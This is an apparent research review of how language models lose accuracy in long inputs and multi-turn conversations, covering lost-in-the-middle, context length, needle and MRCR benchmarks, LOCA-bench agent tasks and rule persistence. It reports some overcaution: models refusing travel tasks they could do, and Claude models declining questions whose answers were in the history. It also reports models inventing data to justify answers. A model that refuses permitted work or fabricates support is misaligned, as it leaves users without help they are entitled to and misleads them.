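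Distractors probably explain much of that loss. When the five older models got a problem in the middle wrong, 76 percent of their wrong answers were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 percent when the problem was at the end. When the surrounding text was neutral news and encyclopedia text, four of the five showed no clear dip. The test also moves the question itself, whereas in a chat the new question always comes last. When Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal score. So the test is most relevant to an assistant that must return to a request it has not yet answered.

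Position may no longer matter much when the task is only to find a passage. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 found a hidden passage at any depth in an input of 1 million tokens. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites findings that positional bias varies with the model and the task, and that it is marginal in practical retrieval systems, where distractors can also occupy the favoured positions.

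Theorists disagree about the cause of the bias. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the architecture. In a deep transformer where each token can only draw on earlier ones, the beginning and end of the input influence the output more than the middle does, even before training. The dip in the middle deepened relative to the end during the first 100 steps of training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the bias to the training data instead. Tasks that require recall from far back favour the beginning, tasks that mostly require recent text favour the end, and training on both produces the U-shape. The smaller dips in three of the four newer models suggest that training can at least offset any bias from the architecture.

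### Length alone

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the other explanations and see whether any loss in performance remained. They split short problems that models can usually solve into the evidence, which holds the necessary facts, and the question. They put the evidence first, where models find text most easily, followed by up to 30,000 tokens of filler and then the question. The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

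To check that a model could still retrieve the evidence, a separate run required it to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. With essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recited 97 percent of the exam questions perfectly at 30,000 tokens, the same as without filler. But its accuracy on those questions fell from 63 to 39 percent.

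The essays could still have caused some of this loss by distracting the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Finally, they *masked* the filler, which sets the attention weights on it to zero. The model then attends to the same tokens as in the short problem, and the only difference is that the question is 30,000 positions further from the evidence. This table gives the percentage points each model lost at 30,000 tokens.

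| Model and task | Essays | Blank spaces | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding numbers | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, adding numbers | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B, school maths | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, exam questions | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
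| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |

A model cannot attend to masked text, so masked filler can neither dilute its attention nor distract it. In these tests, performance still dropped when the filler was masked, so dilution and distractors cannot be the whole cause of context rot. Distance between the evidence and the question does not explain all of the loss either. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17 when the blank spaces came before the evidence and the question followed it directly.

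The paper's summary reports drops of 13.9 to 85 percent, which are percentage points. Both ends of that range come from the two small models, and the table includes some smaller drops. Retrieval was also not always perfect. Mistral's recitation of the exam questions fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens, and Llama's recitation of the number lists fell by 17. A model that can recite a passage on request may still overlook part of it when solving the problem.

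Larger models did much better. Du and colleagues used blank spaces to lengthen the inputs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model. GPT-4o and Gemini added the numbers perfectly at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and no more than about 3 on the other tasks. Gemini gained 6 points on school maths and lost no more than 4 on any other task.

The Claude results are hard to trust. The model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text but Claude 3.5 in the results table, and the table's Claude rows for adding numbers and for programming are identical. The starting score of 90.2 percent matches 148 of the 164 programming problems, while every other score for adding numbers is a whole percentage, so the adding row is probably a copying error. Claude's accuracy on exam questions also fell from 82 to about 15 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing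 among four options. A fall that large suggests refusals or wrongly formatted answers more than weaker reasoning.

Liu objects that masking is not a fair test of length, because models record each token's place in the input and never see a gap of 30,000 empty positions in training. On exam questions, Liu reproduced the loss from masking, with drops of 11 to 18 points on Qwen2.5-7B once the filler reached 7,500 tokens. But in the secret-code test, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Blank spaces are unusual input too. On exam questions with 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 with neutral text, 53.9 with masked text and 36.0 with blank spaces.

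This objection weakens the claim that length itself does harm. The masked results still mean that dilution isn't the only possible cause of a loss, but the loss they show may come from a strange gap that no real conversation contains. Liu's evidence is also limited, because it comes mostly from models of 3 billion parameters or fewer and the comparison on exam questions stops at 4,096 tokens. Nobody in this exchange has shown how tens of thousands of tokens of ordinary, neutral text affect reasoning in a large model.

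Du and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, which teaches models to expect text at some positions more than at others. Another explanation is that models reason less before answering when their input contains other text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of hard maths and science problems. On the science questions, the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 10,762 to 3,711 tokens per question, and its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoned 74 percent less when a science question followed an unrelated problem in the same chat, but its accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point.

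The missing reasoning was mostly checking. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, cut the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases without filler, and in 46 percent with 16,000 tokens of filler. Words the model uses when it starts to check its work, such as "wait" and "alternatively", became rarer. The model mentioned the plays only briefly in its reasoning, to dismiss them as irrelevant. Because the model could see the plays, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of dilution. But it shows how irrelevant text could lower accuracy even when the model finds every fact it needs.

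### What removing the irrelevant text gains

Du and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce the harm from long inputs by shortening them. They asked the model to copy out the relevant evidence, then started a new request with only that evidence and the question. On school maths problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, close to its 70.6 percent without filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a separate document question-answering test. The method needs an extra request that reads the whole input, and it fails if the model copies the wrong passages. The researchers left small models out of the document test because those models' copying errors made the results worse.

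*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) removed the risk of copying errors by using benchmarks in which software can identify exactly what each answer needs. One of them, BABILong, hides simple facts about people and objects in text from old books. Arjmandi kept every fact and cut the surrounding text until the input was a quarter of its original length. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.20 to 0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.33 to 0.43. The stronger models hardly changed: Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 0.73 and GPT-5.5 rose from 0.93 to 0.95.

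Cutting the same amount from the middle without regard to content lowered Opus 4.7's score from 0.72 to 0.28 and GPT-5.5's from 0.92 to 0.31. Perfect selection raised these two models' scores by at most 0.02, though it might help more on inputs longer than the 32,000-token maximum tested. On MRCR, a test of reproducing one particular reply from a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 lower after Arjmandi removed only the exchanges that the answer did not need.

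## How much current models lose in long inputs

The experiments on the four effects mostly used small or older models, and many tested inputs no longer than about 32,000 tokens. Leading assistants now accept about a million tokens. How much accuracy they lose as inputs approach that length depends heavily on the task, and the best-known test is one of the easiest.

### Finding one planted sentence

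In 2023 Greg Kamradt published a test called the needle in a haystack. The tester puts one sentence (the needle) somewhere in a long document of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. Kamradt used essays by Paul Graham as the haystack. Leading models get almost every question right. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) warns that these scores led people to think models had largely mastered long inputs.

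The task is easy for reasons that often don't hold in a conversation. The question repeats words from the needle, so a keyword search could find the needle. For example, one of Chroma's questions, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", shares "best", "writing" and "college classmate" with its needle. Nothing else in the document resembles the answer, and one sentence is enough to answer the question.

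A high score also doesn't show how well a model handles untested lengths. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose results on needle tests looked nearly perfect but stopped at 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 accepted inputs of up to 1 million tokens, and its scores fell beyond 256,000.

### Tests that a word search cannot pass

The benchmark NoLiMa (2025) removes the words that the question and the needle share. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the needle is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To recognise the sentence as relevant, the model must have learned that the museum is in Helsinki. As inputs get longer, accuracy falls much more on such questions than on plain needle questions. But Chroma points out that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so the benchmark tests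 a model's knowledge as well as its ability to search.

People in conversation often refer to things without repeating the words, as in "book the second one". They may also ask whether they mentioned something, such as an allergy, when they never did. AbsenceBench (2025) tests a related skill, identifying which piece of a text is missing, and accuracy there also declines as the input grows.

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) is the benchmark that most resembles a chat. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about the sea eight times, then ask for the fifth poem in the final message. The other seven poems are distractors, which the model can rule out only by their order in the conversation. The score measures how closely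 the model's copy matches the original reply.

Graphwalks tests whether a model can follow a chain of facts. The input lists the links in a network of randomly named nodes, and the model must find the nodes it can reach from a given starting node. Each step depends on the one before, and the links it needs are scattered through the text. A longer input means a larger network, so Chroma objects that the test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of a harder problem.

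Latent List avoids this by having the model track a fixed number of changes to a Python list while the tester pads the input. Padding with extra changes that cancel each other out lowers scores more than padding with print statements, which don't affect the list.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma sells a database that searches stored text for passages to send to a model, so it benefits if developers believe long inputs are unreliable. It published its code, so anyone can rerun the tests. The 18 models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3, which were the leading models in July 2025 and are now several generations old.

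In the needle experiments, Chroma kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the text around them. It tested every combination at 8 input lengths and 11 needle positions, for a total of 194,480 calls. The models refused 69 times. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

The first experiment varied how closely the question resembled the needle. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured the similarity with five *embedding models*, which turn text into lists of numbers that are closer when the meanings are closer. In short inputs, the stronger language models did well on even the least similar pairs, so the pairs were not too hard. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster on the less similar pairs.

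The models did about as well on this task with the needle in the middle as at either end, unlike those in the original *Lost in the Middle* experiment, where the other passages were similar to the question.

To test distractors, Chroma used a needle that models usually found and wrote four sentences that almost answered the question about the college classmate. They gave a professor's advice, the college classmate's worst advice, a high school classmate's advice, and advice the writer no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. Wrong answers most often repeated the college classmate's worst advice or the high school classmate's advice.

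When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to respond that they could not find the answer, while the GPT models often gave confident wrong answers. A user can repeat information the model couldn't find, but may never notice a confident mistake.

Chroma also tested haystacks with their sentences shuffled, and all 18 models did better on these than on essays that followed a line of thought. Chroma had expected shuffling to make the needle harder to spot, and has no explanation for the result. If it holds more widely, tests with random filler understate the loss in real conversations, which mostly make sense from one sentence to the next. Liu's neutral text, which did little damage, had no line of thought either.

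In another experiment, models had to copy a text made of one repeated word with a single odd one in it, such as "apples" among many copies of "apple". The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. All the models copied less accurately as the text grew, and they put the odd word in the right place more often when it came near the beginning. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce words that were not in the input, and Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote unrelated text about going to the beach. These results are a poor guide to chats, where answers are usually short, because in this task the answer grows with the input and each mistake becomes part of what the model reads next.

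### A short prompt against a full history

The most relevant of Chroma's experiments used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. Chroma gave each model 306 questions with two versions of the input. The full version contained the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the focused version contained only the parts needed for the answer, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better on the focused version.

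The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. The history contained both dates, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it did not. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

This is good evidence that premise 2 holds for the models of 2025, because the questions are about conversations and the prompts differ only in the irrelevant text. It is weaker evidence for structured memory. Chroma built the focused prompts from the benchmark's labels, which mark where each answer is, and then corrected them by hand. Software picking 300 tokens out of 113,000 without such labels will sometimes pick the wrong ones, so the experiment measures a rough upper limit on the gain from selection.

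### When the model collects the text itself

In all these tests the model receives all the text at once. An assistant that works with tools starts with a short request, and its context fills up as it reads emails, files and search results. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) argue in *LOCA-bench* that tests such as RULER miss this situation because they need only one step. RULER is a 2024 benchmark that asks models to find and combine scattered facts.

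LOCA-bench has 15 tasks of the kind an office assistant might do. In one, the model has to find the dates of all final exams in a university's course software and in emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but LOCA-bench varies the amount of reading from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens by adding courses, messages and irrelevant announcements. Each task has five versions at each length, so every score is based on 75 runs. A run counts as successful only if the final result is entirely correct. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

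| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
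| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

At 8,000 tokens, the open-weight models (the last four rows), which anyone can download and run, did as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini. At 256,000 tokens, the closed models did much better than the open-weight ones, but even the best model completed only about one task in five.

Zeng and colleagues read through the runs and found four kinds of failure that they had rarely seen in short contexts.

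- **Incomplete reasoning.** In the exam task, a model ignored the exams announced by email and never looked up which course each exam belonged to.
- **Forgotten instructions.** A model had to add results to a file without changing its column names. It did not open the file and used other names.
- **Stopping early.** A model searching a shop's catalogue read the first 100 products, found no match and concluded that there was none. The shop had more than 200 products.
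- **Altered facts.** A model correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

An assistant that misremembers a hotel price from fifty messages ago would be making the fourth mistake. The third mistake also shows up in the totals. As the amount to read grew past 96,000 tokens, most models stopped increasing their number of tool calls, so they read a shrinking share of what they needed.

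Part of the decline comes from tasks overflowing the model's window rather than from context rot. At the 128,000 setting, Claude Opus 4.5 used an average of 433,000 tokens per task, more than twice its window, so the software dropped the oldest text and the model had to fetch it again. But Gemini 3 Flash used only about 101,000 tokens at that setting, a tenth of its window, and GPT-5.2 used about 141,000 of its 400,000. Gemini's accuracy still fell by 43 points from the shortest setting, and GPT-5.2's by 33.

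The amount of work also grows with the amount of text, even though the instructions don't change. A model that handles each record correctly 99 percent of the time, at any context length, would process 50 records without error in 61 percent of runs, but 200 records in only 13 percent. The LOCA-bench results cannot show how much of the fall comes from these compounding errors and how much from the model getting worse at each step, though failures such as stopping early suggest that the model does get worse.

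The researchers also tried several ways to shorten the context at the 128,000 setting. Deleting old tool results or replacing the history with a summary changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction, which could be chance with 75 runs. Letting the model write a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result helped more, raising accuracy from 38.7 to 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, from 21.3 to 30.7 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 10.7 to 24.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This gain is not all due to a shorter input, because a program also reads every page of a catalogue without stopping early.

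Agent software did not always improve results. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0 percent of the tasks on its own and 26.7 percent inside Anthropic's agent software, which can summarise the history and start helper agents. The model often started helpers without giving them the tools they needed, and their useless reports filled up its context.

### Scores at up to a million tokens

LOCA-bench tested models from late 2025, and 2026 models have improved quickly on some long inputs. The improvement is clearest on the eight-needle version of MRCR at around 1 million tokens.

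| Model | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 |

The first five scores come from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which reproduces figures that Anthropic released. CodingFleet lists the scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published the last two scores, which cover inputs between 512,000 and 1 million tokens. The rows may therefore not match exactly in input length or settings. CodingFleet and AI Insight Log differ by no more than about 2 points on the models they both list.

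The decline has also moved to greater lengths. CodingFleet reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9 percent between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens and 26.3 percent at 1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 91.5 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and lost about 18 points in the next range. GPT-6 Astra lost less than 4 points between the same two ranges. A chat of 200 exchanges at 1,000 tokens each is 200,000 tokens long, which is shorter than the inputs in either range. Premise 2 hardly applies to a model like this any more when the task is to find an earlier passage that the user can point to exactly.

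Willison's suggestion that OpenAI may have solved a persistent problem with long inputs is therefore reasonable for this kind of lookup. The scores are a limited guide to everyday use, though, because OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort and warns that the version in ChatGPT may answer slightly differently. Someone who uses a cheaper model or a lower setting may get a worse result.

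GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 are newer than the models in the table. They may well do better, but a newer model does not always beat its predecessor on this test. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6.

Open-weight models probably lose more accuracy in long inputs than closed models do. On a version of the needle test with 1 million tokens of input, CodingFleet reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 78 percent with one needle and 41 percent with eight. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 99 and 89 percent on the same tests. These figures come from one company's blog, but they are consistent with the losses that Zhang, Huang and colleagues found in DeepSeek V4 Pro and other recent open models.

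### What remains on harder tasks

Graphwalks shows a larger loss than MRCR even in strong models. According to the website Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 on the 256,000-token version and 79.4 on the 1-million-token version. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of correct nodes that the model listed with the share of listed nodes that were correct. Mythos 5 shares its weights with Claude Fable 5, the version Anthropic released to the public in mid-2026.

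These scores are much better than those of slightly older models. CodingFleet reports a score of 45.4 for GPT-5.5 on the same task at 1 million tokens, and about 40 for Claude Opus 4.6. So the loss is shrinking on this task too, but more slowly than on MRCR.

The benchmark also includes a "parents" task, in which the model only has to list the nodes that link directly to a given node. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on it at 1 million tokens, 18 points more than on the task that requires following a chain of links. The inputs are equally long, so the difference comes from having to use one retrieved fact to decide which to look for next. Questions about a long conversation can also require this. To answer "Can we still afford the trip?", an assistant has to find the current budget, work out which bookings the user kept, and look up the price of each.

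The longer input also contains a larger network, which makes the problem harder, so Mythos 5 would have lost some of the 12 points even if length had no effect. Chroma tested the models of 2025 on tasks that stayed equally hard as the text grew, but no published score for the current models comes from a test like that at up to a million tokens. The evidence suggests that the strongest models now lose almost nothing on simple lookup but still lose some accuracy on questions that combine many passages, though nobody has cleanly measured how much.

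Companies have started to test long inputs in a way that makes this loss harder to measure. Anthropic's system card (the document that describes a new model's tests and risks) for Mythos 5 still reported Graphwalks. In the next card, for Claude Opus 5, the only test under "Long context" is ProgramBench. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 also uses only that test.

ProgramBench gives a model a finished program and its documentation, and the model has to write new source code that behaves the same way, without internet access. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. Anthropic scored 166 of the 200 tasks, excluding those on which the original program often failed the tests. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3 percent and Opus 5 passed 85.4 percent.

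Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure because its tasks resemble real work and the model's context grows up to the full million tokens. The scores show that current models can do demanding work with a very long history. But ProgramBench has no short version of its tasks, so a model that scored 87.6 percent might have scored 95 percent with a tidier context, or the same.

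## What goes wrong in dialogue even when the history is short

A conversation of six short messages fills less than 1 percent of a million-token window, but models often do worse on it than on a single message with the same content. A larger window cannot fix this, because the whole history already fits.

### One instruction in several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add, one at a time, that he is fighting his sister, he makes 20 an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours"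 after the fourth message has to abandon that answer after the fifth, because melting raises the time to five hours.

The other tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents. In four of the six tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces, so the model could have several tries, compared with only one when it was given the complete instruction.

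A lower score in conversation could mean that splitting the instruction lost information, so the researchers also sent all the pieces together as a bulleted list in one message. On average, the 15 models scored 95 percent as high on the list as on the original instruction, but only 61 percent as high when the pieces came one per message. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 97 percent of the database queries correctly from the complete instruction, 95 percent from the list and 44 percent in conversation.

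The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, sent one per message, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when there were only two pieces. Performance drops when a later message changes the answer to an earlier one, but not when the model can handle each message separately. For example, neither model translated a document worse when it arrived two sentences per message than when it arrived all at once.

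Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran every instruction ten times. The score at the 90th percentile, which they call aptitude, was 16 percent lower in the conversation than with the complete instruction, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. So a model that fails in one conversation may well succeed in another with the same user and the same problem.

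Making the model less random did not fix this. At a temperature of zero, where a model picks the most likely next token, GPT-4o's gap shrank to 2.8 points on complete instructions but stayed at about 30 in conversation. A one-token difference in an early reply changes the input for later replies, so the conversations diverge.

### Newer models lose less, but they still lose

ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, named the study an outstanding paper. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

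*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used the same method on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1, and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so how well a model handles single requests only imperfectly predicts how well it handles conversation.

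A third test, in Liu, Zhu and colleagues' *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), found no improvement. They kept the four tasks with right or wrong answers and put the pieces in a logical order, because Laban's team had shuffled them and a strange order might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to conversation. GPT-5.2 still fell from 91 to 48.5 percent, below the 53.6 percent that the much older GPT-4o-mini scored in the same conversations. (Liu and colleagues print 92.7 as the first figure, but the four task scores average 91.1.) DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 94.7 to 60.8 percent even though it reasoned before answering.

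These results support a loss of 14 to 43 points, depending on the model and tasks. Neither Li's nor Liu's group tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, which may lose less.

### Wrong answers that stay in the transcript

Laban and colleagues traced much of the loss to early guesses. On the Python and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 percent when they made their first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 percent when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and harder problems may also invite earlier guesses.

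The later answers also look like edits of the earlier ones. In four of the tasks, the final attempts were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the complete instruction, and even the correct Python programs were 27 percent longer. When a new message contradicted something the model had assumed, the model tended to add to its old answer instead of starting again.

The researchers tried two remedies, which let us estimate how much the old answers matter. One repeated the user's information in every message, and the other repeated it once in a final message. The table gives average scores on four tasks, in percent.

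| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, plus all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains the same pieces as the list in the second row, but it comes after a conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in the second row and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, even though the final message gave them everything they needed in one place. Restating the request therefore recovered about half of the loss, and most of the other half came from the earlier conversation, which was still in the transcript.

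Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Scores for calling software tools rose by 22.3 points, while scores for writing Python functions fell by 13.3, probably because an earlier draft of a program often contains code worth keeping. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, the change corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers and made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong.

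Some of those answers would have changed anyway, since the model was writing them a second time. Li and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-14B rewrite the final answer in 40 conversations, both with and without the old replies. Rewriting without the old replies raised the score by 36 points more than rewriting with them. The 40 conversations were a selected group, so a gain that size is not typical.

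The model did worse because of what its earlier replies contained, not because of their length. On 264 conversations, the researchers replaced those replies with "Acknowledged", written either once or enough times to match the original word count. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short version and 6.8 with the long one.

The next experiment replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the complete instruction. Replacing a reply helped in 32 percent of cases, made no difference in 58 percent and did harm in 11 percent. Whether it helped had almost nothing to do with how far the reply was from the end, so a sliding window cannot identify the harmful replies. Identifying them by replacement also requires the correct answer, which an assistant in use does not have.

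### The same question inside a dialogue

In these experiments the user reveals the problem gradually, but models can also do worse in dialogue when the final question is complete and they have all the data. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, built a benchmark of 800 travel problems, such as working out the price of a group's train tickets or the shortest walk between several sights. Each problem has two versions. In one, the model receives the question and data as a single task. In the other, the same question comes at the end of a short chat with a travel assistant that has already searched for trains or hotels, and the search results contain the same data.

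Seven of the eight models scored between about 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored just above 0.70 because it often tried to write a program instead of answering. Scores were substantially lower inside the dialogue. The drop was larger for small models such as Qwen3 4B, but it was also statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One question asks for the last train that reaches London before sunset, which the prompt gives as 19:57. In the dialogue version, a model recommended a train that arrives at 9:27 p.m. and gave the time of sunset as 9:20 p.m. The answer contradicts both the data and itself. It also fits a pattern that the researchers saw often in the dialogues, where the model answered first and justified the answer afterwards, sometimes with invented data. They describe several other kinds of failure:

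- The model refused a task it could do, or asked for information it already had.
- It used a shortcut, such as judging from street names whether a museum lies south of a restaurant when it had the coordinates of both.
- It turned a rule around, for example by charging 33 percent of the ticket price after a 33 percent discount.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time. Spreading the isolated problem over a few messages lowered the scores, and merging the dialogue into one message raised them. Removing the descriptions of the search tools often helped too. Telling the model that it was a travel assistant, without any dialogue, lowered the scores of about half the models. The models also gave much shorter replies in the dialogue, although nobody had asked them to, and an instruction to take more time on hard questions did not make the replies longer.

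In contrast, Laban and colleagues found that models with longer replies did worse on five of their six tasks. The two findings are compatible because in both cases the model commits to an answer too soon. A long reply early in a conversation makes many assumptions about things the user has not mentioned yet, and a short reply to a complete question leaves out the reasoning.

Kartáč and colleagues left out models that reason privately before they answer, because a travel assistant has to respond quickly and cheaply. Private reasoning would probably close some of the gap, since it restores the missing intermediate steps. But when instructions were revealed gradually, the reasoning models o3 (from OpenAI) and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models.

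### Rules that the model can repeat but does not follow

Users also set rules that should hold for the rest of a conversation, such as "answer in exactly three bullet points" or "never recommend anything over $50". Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether seven models still followed such a rule after 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 turns. The messages in between stayed on the subject without repeating the rule. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the new question and obeyed the rule.

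The distance made little difference, with an average success rate of 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Success varied much more between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never failed, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 94.4 percent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62.4 percent, accounting for 47 of the 79 failures.

Some models got worse in longer conversations. On a set of 40 conversations, GPT-5.4 fell from 96 percent at turn 12 to 82.5 percent at turn 50, and Gemini fell from 54 to 32.5 percent. In a separate check without Gemini, the other six models still followed 90 percent of rules about numbers, formats and logic at turn 50. The number rules they broke all required the model to count something in its own reply, such as words. Models find that hard in any setting, so conversation length may not be the cause.

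Rules with a condition, like the price limit, scored lowest, and remembered facts scored highest. The scores for the other kinds are less certain. Zhu and Yuan list rules about playing a role among the weakest in their text, at 89.7 percent, but among the strongest in their table, at 95.2 percent. The table's five scores for GPT-5.4-mini also average 89 percent, while the model's overall score is 98.4 percent.

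For each failure, the researchers went back to the same point in the conversation and asked the model to list its instructions. In 70 of the 79 cases it could state the rule it had just broken. This suggests that the difficulty is not finding the rule in the history, and that a memory system that retrieves it would not help. But the result is less certain than it looks. In a smaller check with ten cases per model, Gemini never restated the rule and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once, although Claude obeyed it six times. In one example Claude refused to state it, so the question may measure willingness to disclose instructions as well as memory.

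Reminders worked better than the recall results suggest. After a failure, a message repeating the rule restored full compliance in 53 percent of cases for Gemini and in 67 to 100 percent for the others. Zhu and Yuan also had software put the current rule in front of every message, check each reply against it and ask for another attempt if the reply broke it. At turn 12 this raised compliance from 54 to 78.4 percent for Gemini, from 88 to 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 96 to 99.2 for GPT-5.4. Repeating the rule accounted for about 62 percent of the improvement and used 13 percent more tokens.

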